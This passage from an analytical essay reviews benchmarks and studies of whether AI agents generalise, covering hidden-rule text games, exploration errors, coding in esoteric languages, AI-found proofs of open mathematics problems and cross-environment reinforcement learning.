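The method goes back to the counterfactual tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which took 11 kinds of task that language models did well and changed a normally unstated assumption in each. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. Adding digits and carrying works the same way in both, so a model that has learned the procedure should manage both, while a model that has learned the usual answers should fail in base 9.

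Other tasks used a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and logic problems whose premises contradicted common sense. To check that a model had understood the changed assumption, the researchers also asked it a much simpler question, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9.

GPT-4 and other models of that time did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions.

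This inference holds only if the two versions are equally hard. The researchers chose bases close to ten partly for that reason, but most people would also do worse in base 9. As in the planning experiments, the instructions gave the models the rules, so the models had to apply a rule that contradicted the usual one but not discover it.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents could find such rules by playing. It uses 20 text games written with rules that don't appear in existing games, and some of the rules are deliberately counterintuitive. The agent gets a goal and a list of valid actions, reads what each action does, and receives a score at the end of the episode. It then plays the game again and can use what it remembers from earlier episodes. Most games last five episodes, and five harder ones last ten. Each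 agent plays the full series of episodes for each game three times, starting each time with no memory of the other attempts.

Ten of the games are fixed, so every episode presents the same situation. The other ten are reshuffled, so the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same. An agent can improve at a fixed game by repeating whatever scored well last time, but in a reshuffled game it has to learn why the action worked.

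The researchers convert each score into a percentage of a reference score. The reference is the best possible result where they could establish it and an estimate elsewhere. They report each agent's peak score, mean score and learning slope, which is the number of points it gains per episode along the best-fitting line. An agent that scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90 over five episodes has a peak of 90, a mean of 50 and a slope of 17. The five harder games count three times as much as the others in the overall averages.

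### Getting promoted by stealing lunch

In the office game, SynergyCorp, the player has 30 actions per episode to win promotions from a series of bosses. The player chooses among eight kinds of behaviour, including stealing lunch, talking in buzzwords and taking a selfie while working overtime. The behaviours form four hidden pairs, and each type of boss ranks the pairs differently. Objects on a boss's desk reveal the type, but some are decoys.

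Other rules penalize simple strategies. Repeating an action makes it less effective, so alternating between the two behaviours in a pair works better. Combining the overtime selfie with buzzwords removes all of the boss's approval and adds eight demerits, whereas using buzzwords right after stealing a lunch earns a bonus. Some bosses also change their preferences halfway to a promotion. The bosses are different in every episode, so remembering that lunch theft pleased the first boss doesn't help much with the next one.

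Claude Opus 5.5 peaked at 90% in this game, just below the best human player's 91%, and gained about 15 points per episode. GPT-6 Astra's peak averaged 68%, but its three attempts differed greatly. GPT-5 Mini, a much weaker model, reached only 16%.

An agent that kept working hard could not have improved the way Opus 5.5 did. However, stealing lunch is one of the eight listed valid actions, and an agent that tries each once will see which ones the boss likes. The contradiction may therefore delay it by only a few moves, and most of the difficulty probably lies in learning what the desks mean. The benchmark also has no matching version of SynergyCorp in which hard work is rewarded, so nobody can calculate a retention ratio to show how much the contradiction itself hurt performance. The overall scores can't isolate that effect either, because they combine rules that contradict expectations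 with rules that are only unfamiliar.

### Agents against the best human players

Li and colleagues recruited students to play the same games, with 21 to 30 per game. The table compares the students with agents that all used OpenCode, an open-source harness that lets a model run code and keep files.

| Player | Peak | Mean | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
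| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| Best three humans in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Best five humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |
| All human players | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.8 |

The best humans have the highest peak score, but Opus 5.5's mean is 7.5 points higher than theirs, and Astra's is also higher. Li and colleagues' explanation is that people try more varied strategies, some of which fail badly and some of which are excellent, while agents find something that works and repeat it reliably.

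The way the researchers chose the top human groups also explains part of the difference. For each game, they picked the players with the highest peak scores after seeing the results, so the "best human" is up to 20 different people. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 25 players would score about two standard deviations above the average, through both skill and luck. The agents' peaks had no such advantage because they were averaged over three attempts.

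Luck affected scores in some of the games. In Haunted Inn, the player must assign guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. The winning human scored 100% in the first episode, with no earlier episodes to learn from, but averaged only 50%.

Opus 5.5's peak and mean were nearly twice those of the students as a whole. This comparison is not quite fair either, because the agents could write programs and the students could not. In Model Auditor, where players predict the output of an unknown machine, Claude Opus 5 wrote code to fit the machine's hidden formula. The two best human players ran dozens of tests in the early episodes and none in the last. Still, the results don't support the idea that ordinary people learn strange rules much faster than the best agents.

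The evidence that humans and agents differ in style is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared the top three human players in the fixed games with agents built on Opus 5, an older model than Opus 5.5. The agents repeated their actions more closely from one episode to the next than the humans did. When their score had just dropped, the humans went on to beat their previous best in the very next episode in 33% of cases, and the agents did so in 22%. But the researchers chose the human players for their high peak scores, which favours people who set new bests. The humans' 33% is also based on only 39 drops in score, and some of the agents kept no memory between episodes.

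### Remembering a rule or a menu position

In Poisoner, one of the reshuffled games, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts. In one attempt, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of the five episodes, even though the king had rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, compared the dishes the king had accepted, ruled out sourness and temperature as causes, and then tested saltiness.

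To measure how much agents rely on repetition, Li and colleagues also ran a version of the reshuffled games that repeated the same situation in every episode. Reshuffling cut Claude Sonnet 5's learning slope from 4.9 to 2.2 points per episode, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. By the tenth episode of one SynergyCorp series, Opus 5 could usually choose an effective action at once after looking at a new boss's desk, and it scored 137 points. From the same starting position, Sonnet 5 was still testing each boss's tastes from scratch and scored 67.

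Opus 5.5 and Astra were not part of this comparison, but they gained 5.5 and 6.0 points per episode in the ten reshuffled games, slightly more than in the fixed ones. These gains probably didn't come just from later episodes being easier, since agents that forgot everything between episodes hardly improved or got worse. So the two strongest models must have learned something that still applied when the characters and objects changed. The researchers did not check these two models' records for evidence of rule discovery, so it is unknown whether they found the complete rules.

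### When a summary hides the evidence

An agent that plays many episodes needs some way to remember what happened in earlier ones. The simplest is to keep a record of every action and result. More elaborate methods have the model summarise each episode as lessons or rules, and give it only those in the next episode.

With Kimi K3, the full record gave the highest peak and the steepest slope of the six methods that Li and colleagues compared. But with Opus 5, EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each episode, peaked at 66%, compared with 61% for the full record. Averaged over three models, the full record had the best mean and slope, and a method based on written reflections had the best peak.

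GemForge, a game about combining stones into more valuable gems, shows how a summary can harm an agent's play. An Opus 5 agent using EvoTest fused jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its rewritten instructions then forbade fusing any gems above the lowest tier, which ruled out combinations it had not tried, including one that would have worked. It scored 83 out of a possible 791 points in each of the last three episodes. Li and colleagues note that this one case doesn't prove that summarising caused the overall differences.

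*S3Gym* is a benchmark that lets models practise seven text games before a separate test. Summaries of that practice worked well when a few reusable rules could capture it, but they often did worse than the raw history when success depended on exact details of the situation.

These results complicate the contrast between the two accounts. An agent may work out a rule by reasoning in one episode, then follow it in the next just as a navigator follows a method from training. If the summary has replaced the evidence, the agent cannot tell that it drew the conclusion too quickly. Its failure then looks like a lack of reasoning, although part of the cause is that the harness removed the evidence.

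### Stopping too early and planning too little

Agents can also give up on a question when no summary is involved. In another GemForge series, an Opus 5 agent saw one fusion fail, wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", and settled on a plan worth 426 points, a little over half the maximum. The stronger models did no better in this game. Opus 5.5's peak score averaged 50% of the maximum and Astra's 38%, while the best human came within one point of the maximum.

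Settling for a decent plan can be sensible when only a few episodes remain, because a failed experiment uses up gems and lowers that episode's score, but it is harder to justify when there is plenty of time. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent passed work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds, and one of the two was better. A standard algorithm that keeps trying the less-tested option ended up mostly choosing the better agent. The language models usually settled on one agent within a few rounds and kept it to the end, and in many runs they chose the worse one.

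Agents can explore too little, but they can also accept results without checking them enough. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of noisy laboratory measurements, simulated from data scrambled to prevent recall. At each step, a model could test a new candidate or repeat a test on a promising one. Three models spent most of the budget on repeats. Another trusted single readings in one of the simulations, where a high value might have been luck. The over-cautious models repeated fewer tests when the researchers gave them a list of untried candidates, which suggests that they had run short of ideas rather than been reluctant to try them.

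Some of the weakness may come from training. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in simulated environments with no task and measured what share of the important places and objects they found. The small model Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them, but only 18.8% after training that rewarded it for completing tasks.

An agent can also find a rule and still play badly. In Haunted Inn, an Opus 5 agent correctly noted that actors must not stay next to scholars and that guests with lanterns must not stay in the room with the mirror. It then gave each guest the first acceptable room, which left nowhere safe for the last actor. Afterwards it wrote that it needed to reserve rooms in advance, and did so in the next episode.

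The agent had worked out the strange taboos but failed at planning, a skill with many examples in its training data. We would expect the opposite from a pure navigator, which might have a good procedure for assigning rooms but miss the taboos. The agent's score rose from 100 to 115 points after it changed its plan, but the guests had changed too, so the higher score isn't good evidence that the new plan was better.

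### Counting wasted moves

Most of these examples come from reading an agent's notes, which may not match the real reasons for its actions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead count mistakes from the actions alone in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. Their agents move around a grid they can't see in advance, looking for tasks they must complete in a certain order. The tasks resemble finding pasta, sauce and cheese before cooking a meal, but the researchers replace all such names with meaningless symbols.

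At each step, the useful destinations depend on what the agent knows. If it has found no task that is ready to complete, it should head for a cell it hasn't visited, and a wasted move counts as an exploration error. If it knows where the final goal is and has met all the conditions, it should go there, and a wasted move counts as an exploitation error. If it could usefully do either, a wasted move counts as both.

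A move is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. This definition has a loophole, because an agent standing between two destinations could walk back and forth forever and always be approaching one of them. The researchers therefore also keep a score for going over old ground,

$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of loops the agent has closed since it last made progress, $e_t$ counts crossings beyond the second between the same two cells, and $n_t$ counts visits beyond the second to the same cell. When there are several useful destinations, any move that raises $S_t$ without making progress is an error. An agent moving back and forth between two cells makes its first error on the third crossing. The measure allows some backtracking and doesn't require the agent to follow a particular strategy.

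Across 13 models, the logarithm of exploration errors accounted for 95% of the differences in success rate, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. Park and colleagues note that part of this result follows from the design, since an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. The best models of April 2026 succeeded every time, and small changes to the harness reduced both kinds of error.

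Success rates alone may not reveal an agent's preference for familiar ground. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every grid, but Opus explored less in the second half of an episode. In one case, it had two routes of equal length and avoided the one through unvisited cells, which would have given it more information.

### When the rules change during a task

An agent can form expectations from the first 20 steps of a task as well as from training, and a change in the rules can then make them wrong. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) built a grid puzzle whose rules change repeatedly. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the area around it, and some of what it sees is false.

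Special tiles follow a rule that the agent isn't told. If the agent's energy is high, a tile produces a key half the time. If the agent's energy is low and a hazard is nearby, the tile becomes another hazard. Otherwise the tile turns into empty floor. An agent that gets a key from one tile might conclude that all of them hold keys, and then create a hazard by trying the next one when its energy is low and a hazard is nearby.

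The environment also changes every 25 steps, which can make moves less reliable or make them use more energy. Every 50 steps, the agent's location may change. After 100 steps, its own abilities change, so its moves fail more often and looking around uses more energy.

Gemini 3 Pro's win rate fell from 50% on the smallest grid to 38% on the largest, and GPT-5.2's fell from 48% to 26%. Qwen3, without extended reasoning, won one game in 150. Some agents committed too early to a theory about the hidden rules and didn't revise it after a change. The leading models also explored mostly in the first steps and then almost stopped. An agent watching for changes would explore again when its moves began to fail.

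The low success rates are weaker evidence against the agents than they seem. By default, the map contains only two keys, so the third has to come from a special tile or from a cell whose contents are hidden until the agent spends resources to reveal them. There are two special tiles, each with a 50% chance of giving a key. If the test games followed these defaults, even an agent that knew the rule would get a key from at least one of the tiles only $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$ of the time, and in the other games it would have to find one in the hidden cells. Without results from human players or a program that knew the rules, it is hard to say what a good score would be.

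The games are also a weak test of how agents cope when their own abilities change. The leading models' winning games lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, so most probably ended before the change at step 100. The changes every 25 steps are more informative, because a typical win included at least one such change on all but the smallest grid. The results come from models at least two generations old. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also found that on the largest grid, the weaker GPT-5 mini won 30% of its games and GPT-5.2 won 26%, a difference of only two wins with 50 games per model.

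## What do successes in programming and mathematics show?

Agents do best in programming and mathematics, where data is plentiful and answers can be checked quickly. Haldar and the ARC team credit these conditions for agents' success. But the same conditions would help a general reasoner as much as an agent that navigates familiar problems, so high scores in these fields are weak evidence for either view on their own.

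A sceptic can also make the navigator account fit any repair by calling it an adaptation of an earlier one, and any proof by calling it a combination of known lemmas. The account's predictions differ from those of general reasoning only if it includes the claim that agents' performance depends on familiarity. In that case, agents should do much worse when a programming task becomes less familiar but no harder, and their proofs should contain little that mathematicians didn't already have.

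### Remembering the repository

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from popular public Python projects, whose bug reports, fixes and discussions are all online. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested whether models remember these projects. The researchers gave models the text of a bug report, without any of the project's files, and asked which file contained the fault. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but 53% on tasks from projects outside the benchmark.

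A model can often guess which file has the bug without remembering anything, because bug reports tend to mention the faulty feature and Python projects follow common naming conventions. The extra 23 points do suggest memory. But someone who had maintained one of these projects for years would also know where to look, and would still have to work out the repair.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more careful test. Human experts split each bug report into small pieces, ordered from broad to specific, and reveal them over several rounds. At first the model sees only the task's ID and a few pieces. After each answer, the experts check whether it contains details that the prompt had not yet given. A model that names an obscure function before it appears in the prompt has probably seen the task before. The test was a response to OpenAI's conclusion that SWE-bench Verified no longer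 reliably measures the coding ability of the best models.

Private code is much less likely than public code to be in a model's training data. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, includes tasks from public projects and from the private code of start-up companies. GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%. Their private scores were therefore roughly 65% and 78% of their public scores. But the two sets contain different tasks, so the private code may have been harder to work with. Both models are also more than a year old.

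### The same problems in a strange language

Changing the programming language allows a better comparison, because the problems can stay the same. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems, ranging from adding two numbers to counting how far a list is out of order. Models had to solve them in Python and in five esoteric languages, which their inventors made awkward on purpose. In Brainfuck, eight commands move a pointer along a strip of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. A Shakespeare program reads like the dialogue of a play. In May 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

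The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, none solved more than about 11%, although they had the documentation and, in some versions of the test, up to five attempts with feedback after each. Adding three worked examples raised scores by less than a point on average. This gap between Python and the esoteric languages looked like strong evidence that the models' programming skill depended on familiar languages.

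Three months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave agents the same problems in four of the languages, along with a programmer's usual tools. The agents could edit files, run their programs any number of times, and reuse work from earlier problems. They had three chances per problem to pass six hidden tests. GPT-5.4, which had solved none of the Whitespace problems in the first study, solved all of them.

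| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Average in four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The six agents score within seven points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores span 88 points in the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 repairs Python projects about as well as GPT-5.4, but solved only four of the 80 problems in Brainfuck. We would expect this from an agent whose skill is tied to familiar languages. GPT-5.4 does not fit that description, since its performance barely dropped in the esoteric languages. Its score there was already so close to the maximum that the stronger models of autumn 2026 could not do noticeably better.

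### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

The strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck by hand because it is easy to make mistakes in it. For example, the command sequence `[->+<]` adds the number in one cell to the next cell. It subtracts one, steps right, adds one, steps back, and repeats until the first cell is empty. If the cells are five apart, the programmer has to write five arrows in each direction, and one missing arrow breaks everything that follows.

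The agents instead wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code. A simple function of this kind counts the arrows automatically:

```
def add_into(src, dst):
    steps = dst - src
    return "[-" + ">" * steps + "+" + "<" * steps + "]"
```

On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed all of them. The prompt had not suggested writing a generator.

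When Sharma and colleagues required agents to write Brainfuck directly, Opus 4.6 solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Using JavaScript or Rust instead of Python to generate the code made little difference to GPT-5.4, though Opus did somewhat worse with Rust.

The agents turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one and did badly when they couldn't, but this supports the navigator account less than it seems to. A generator only works if its author knows what each Brainfuck command does, so the agents still needed a correct model of the language, which they tested by running their programs. Human programmers also write translators so that they can work in a language they know. The study had no human participants, but few people could sort a list in handwritten Brainfuck, so the drop from 79 to 29 may mostly reflect how hard the bookkeeping is.

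The researchers then tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents. Written advice barely helped. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it, and GPT-5.4 mini went from five to eight. When they also received a small library of working Python functions, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53. These two agents could carry out the strategy once they had the functions, but they couldn't write the functions themselves. Haiku 4.5 solved only seven problems even with the library.

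The strong agents may have relied partly on memory, because programs that translate other languages into Brainfuck have been public for years. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were completely new to the models. The problems were textbook exercises, so the study provides good evidence that the best agents can work in an unfamiliar language but little evidence about whether they can solve unfamiliar problems. Open problems in mathematics are a better test of that ability, since no training data could contain a solution that nobody had found.

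### Hundreds of open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the solutions are complete for 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal versions of Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

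The forum post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) points out how quickly this happened. In the middle of 2025, the most impressive result was still a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind level with the world's best high-school students. People with heavy AI assistance, rather than AI alone, found some of the recent solutions.

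Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples, which disprove a general conjecture with a single exception. The model therefore did not succeed mainly by searching for exceptions, a task where navigators should excel because a machine can propose candidates and check them one after another. However, a proof that covers every case can still consist of standard parts, so this count doesn't show whether the ideas were new.

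OpenAI's model also failed on most of the problems it tried, solving 372 of about 4,000, or 9%. Fortnow (2026), a complexity theorist, noted in *Open No More* that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the central question in his field. Navigators would do well on the problems closest to existing techniques and fail on the rest, but general reasoners would also fail on the hardest problems. To tell the accounts apart, someone would have to measure how close each problem was to the existing literature before knowing which ones the model had solved.

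Some later results were also of a kind that experts had thought far out of reach. One concerns $\omega$, the smallest exponent for which a computer can multiply two $n \times n$ tables of numbers in roughly $n^\omega$ steps. In October, OpenAI showed that $\omega$ is at most 9/4 by finding a faster method. In November, it proved that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4, which meant showing that no method with a smaller exponent exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving that $\omega$ is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. His surprise is good evidence that the problem was hard, but only indirect evidence of new ideas, because experts can underestimate what existing techniques can do.

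### How an unsolved problem can be familiar

A problem can be open, meaning that nobody has found a path to the goal, even when its problem space is completely familiar. In the proof checker Lean, for example, a state is the list of statements that still need proof, an action is a permitted step of reasoning, and the goal is an empty list, whether the problem is a famous conjecture or a homework exercise. Similarly, a new arrangement of 400 blocks is an unsolved problem in one of the best-known problem spaces in AI.

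Some problems stay open because few people have worked on them. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom collected on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom wondered whether modern techniques unknown to Erdős could solve many of the more obscure ones. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, in some cases because somebody had found a years-old solution.

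Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to evaluate 700 of the conjectures on Bloom's list. According to Sharma and Chopra, the team addressed 13 of them, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding existing solutions in the literature. Those eight show that a model can appear to solve an open problem by finding a published solution that the people who keep the list had missed.

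A shared mistake can also keep a problem open. Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that $\omega$ was 2, and people who believe that will spend their time looking for faster methods rather than for a proof that none exist.

Other problems need a new problem space. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his own results as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. In such cases, much of the achievement is choosing definitions that make the proof short. An AI proof that introduced concepts not closely related to any in the literature would therefore be much stronger evidence against the navigator account than a long proof that used familiar definitions.

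### Inside one proof

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a good case for this question, because experts have compared its steps with earlier work. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials in variables that are each 0 or 1, where the value of the polynomial always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

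$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping $x_1$ changes the value by 0.2, but only when $x_2$ is 1, so its influence is $0.04/2 = 0.02$. The influence of $x_2$ is also 0.02, and that of $x_3$ is 0.01.

Under the Poincaré inequality, a standard result, the influences must add up to at least four times the variance $v$, which measures how much the value varies across inputs. Here the influences add up to 0.30 and $4v$ is 0.29. The inequality implies that at least one of $n$ variables has an influence of at least $4v/n$, but this bound becomes too small to be useful as $n$ grows. In a vote among a million people who choose at random, for instance, a single voter decides the outcome only about once in 1,250 elections.

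Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that influence can't spread so thinly when the polynomial has a low degree $d$. Some variable would always have an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, however many variables there are. (The polynomial for a majority vote has a very high degree, so it is no exception.)

This matters for quantum computing. If a quantum computer reads its input $T$ times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$. An ordinary computer can imitate it by reading an influential bit, fixing that bit's value in the polynomial, and repeating until the answer hardly varies. If influential bits always exist, this takes few readings. The conjecture therefore implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

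Physical Superintelligence, a startup, proved the conjecture in autumn 2026 with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. On the third day of the run, the system had a complete proof that Lean accepted, and it later improved the result twice. Blanc, Docter and colleagues, who had proved a special case that August, then explained the proof for other experts in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026). They organise it around four main steps and discuss how each relates to earlier work.

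| Step, from the foundation up | Earlier work that the experts compare it with |
|---|---|
| Antipodal routing lemma | The butterfly lemma of David Reimer |
| Routing lemma | Poincaré inequalities, in a form for distances |
| Weighted all-pairs inequality | The Poincaré inequality and the dual BKR inequality, a relative of a theorem that Reimer proved |
| Certificate-influence inequality | A conjecture of Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang |

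The last step links influence to certificates, which are sets of input bits whose values are enough to determine a function's output. In the vote among a million people, any 500,001 yes votes form a certificate. Lovett and Zhang had studied a version of certificates in connection with this problem, so human researchers had already explored part of this approach.

Each of the four steps closely resembles something in the literature, but none is simply a known theorem, and Blanc and colleagues prove them all. In comments to Physical Superintelligence, the same experts said that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work" and that "everything is brought together in a rather magical way". They praised the combination but didn't call any single idea wholly new.

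The recombination reading fits these comments well, provided that recombination includes formulating and proving new lemmas. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, adds some support, because he thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. But the history of the problem makes it hard to call the combination routine. The people who knew the ingredients best did not combine them into a proof in more than a decade, even though some specialists built whole research programmes around the conjecture. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019, but retracted it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw (Aaronson, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*).

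### Old tricks and a strange new code

Other proofs from the October release offer evidence both of navigating familiar problems and of reasoning generally. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He found this trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as they could be.

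This is direct evidence of recombination, since the model applied a published technique where its author had not. Yet Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and pointed out that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, may contain a newer idea. Such proofs often rely on a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution so that a checker can detect mistakes by reading only a few places. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career. She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which she called "some alien craziness". She would have expected either the long code or the short code, and it was neither.

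If she is right, the model devised a new representation for the problem, which would count against the navigator account. But she wrote this on the first night, while complaining that the paper was almost unreadable. She also described the code as a recursive construction, which is a common way to build codes. A comparison with earlier work, like the one Blanc and colleagues wrote, would be much better evidence of how new the code is.

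### Can scale explain it?

Supporters of the recombination reading can point out that a model has been trained on far more mathematics than any person has read, and can try combinations that no specialist would think of. This breadth probably explains a good deal of the models' success, especially when the combined ideas come from different fields, as in Sauer's example.

But trying many combinations can't be the whole explanation. If mathematics had only 1,000 techniques and a proof used four of them in order, there would be $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, possible sequences. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results took between one and 20 million tokens. Even if the model could reject a sequence after 100 tokens, it could try only 200,000 sequences with 20 million tokens, or one in every five million. So the model must have been good at picking out promising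 combinations before trying them.

That sense could plausibly be a form of recognition learned from a huge number of human proofs, and nothing in a finished proof rules this out. But choosing the right ideas for a problem that everyone else has failed to solve is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning.

### Holding people to the same standard

Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, writes that mathematicians have traditionally ground through examples, guessed at lemmas, and tried to prove them partly to find out why they are wrong. Then they refine the assumptions and look for the right definitions. This is close to how a general reasoner works, building a model and using its failures to correct it. Sauer's remark about tricks describes something more like navigation, so human mathematics evidently involves both.

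That makes it hard to apply a strict test to AI alone. If using a known technique in an unexpected place isn't general reasoning, much of Sauer's own work isn't either. If a proof must introduce a new concept to count as general reasoning, many good human proofs would fail. And if a person had found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, nobody would have said they had only navigated familiar problems.

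Evidence about how the models found their proofs would help more than the proofs themselves, because different procedures could have produced the same result, as with the two agents that fixed the login system. We would want to know whether a model tried a lemma, discovered why it failed and changed it, or went almost directly to a known method. This evidence isn't public for most of OpenAI's results. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

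Nicholas Williams, another mathematician quoted by Proofs and Prompts, pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. The models instead began with precise statements that people had already chosen. Aaronson and Ambainis had turned a vague question about the power of quantum computers into an exact one about polynomials, and Lean could check every attempt to answer it. So people had done much of the work of setting up the problem space before the AI started. The proofs are strong evidence that models can search such a space and extend it with new lemmas, but weak evidence that they could have set it up themselves.

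Sauer's example easily fits the navigator account. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof fits only if inventing four new lemmas, which specialists had missed for years, counts as adapting a known method. We can count it that way, but then the account no longer predicts that agents will fail at mathematics people could do by building on what they know. The navigator and general-reasoning accounts would differ only about other fields, where the navigator account predicts that the same agents will do much worse because the written record is thin and answers are hard to check.

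## Does training in one environment improve agents in others?

Training in one environment should make an agent better in others if it builds general reasoning, but the gains should mostly stay within one domain if the agent learns only how to navigate that domain. Researchers can test this by training a model in one environment and then trying it in held-out environments, which were not used in training. These experiments change the model itself, unlike the text games with hidden rules, where agents improved only by remembering earlier episodes.

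Most of them use reinforcement fine-tuning. The model attempts a task several times, the environment scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the weight on attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its score and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same task. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. This strengthens any habit that raises the score, whether it is a way of working out rules or a trick that works only in that environment.

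### Five environments, each tested against the others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one of five text environments at a time and tested them in all five. The agent buys products from a simulated online shop in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and moves through a grid of rooms in BabyAI. The table gives the change in score in percentage points.

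| Training environment | 3B, same environment | 3B, average of the other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

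Across both models, training added about 46 points in the environment where they trained and 3.4 points in other environments, roughly 7% as much. Of the 40 held-out scores, 28 rose.

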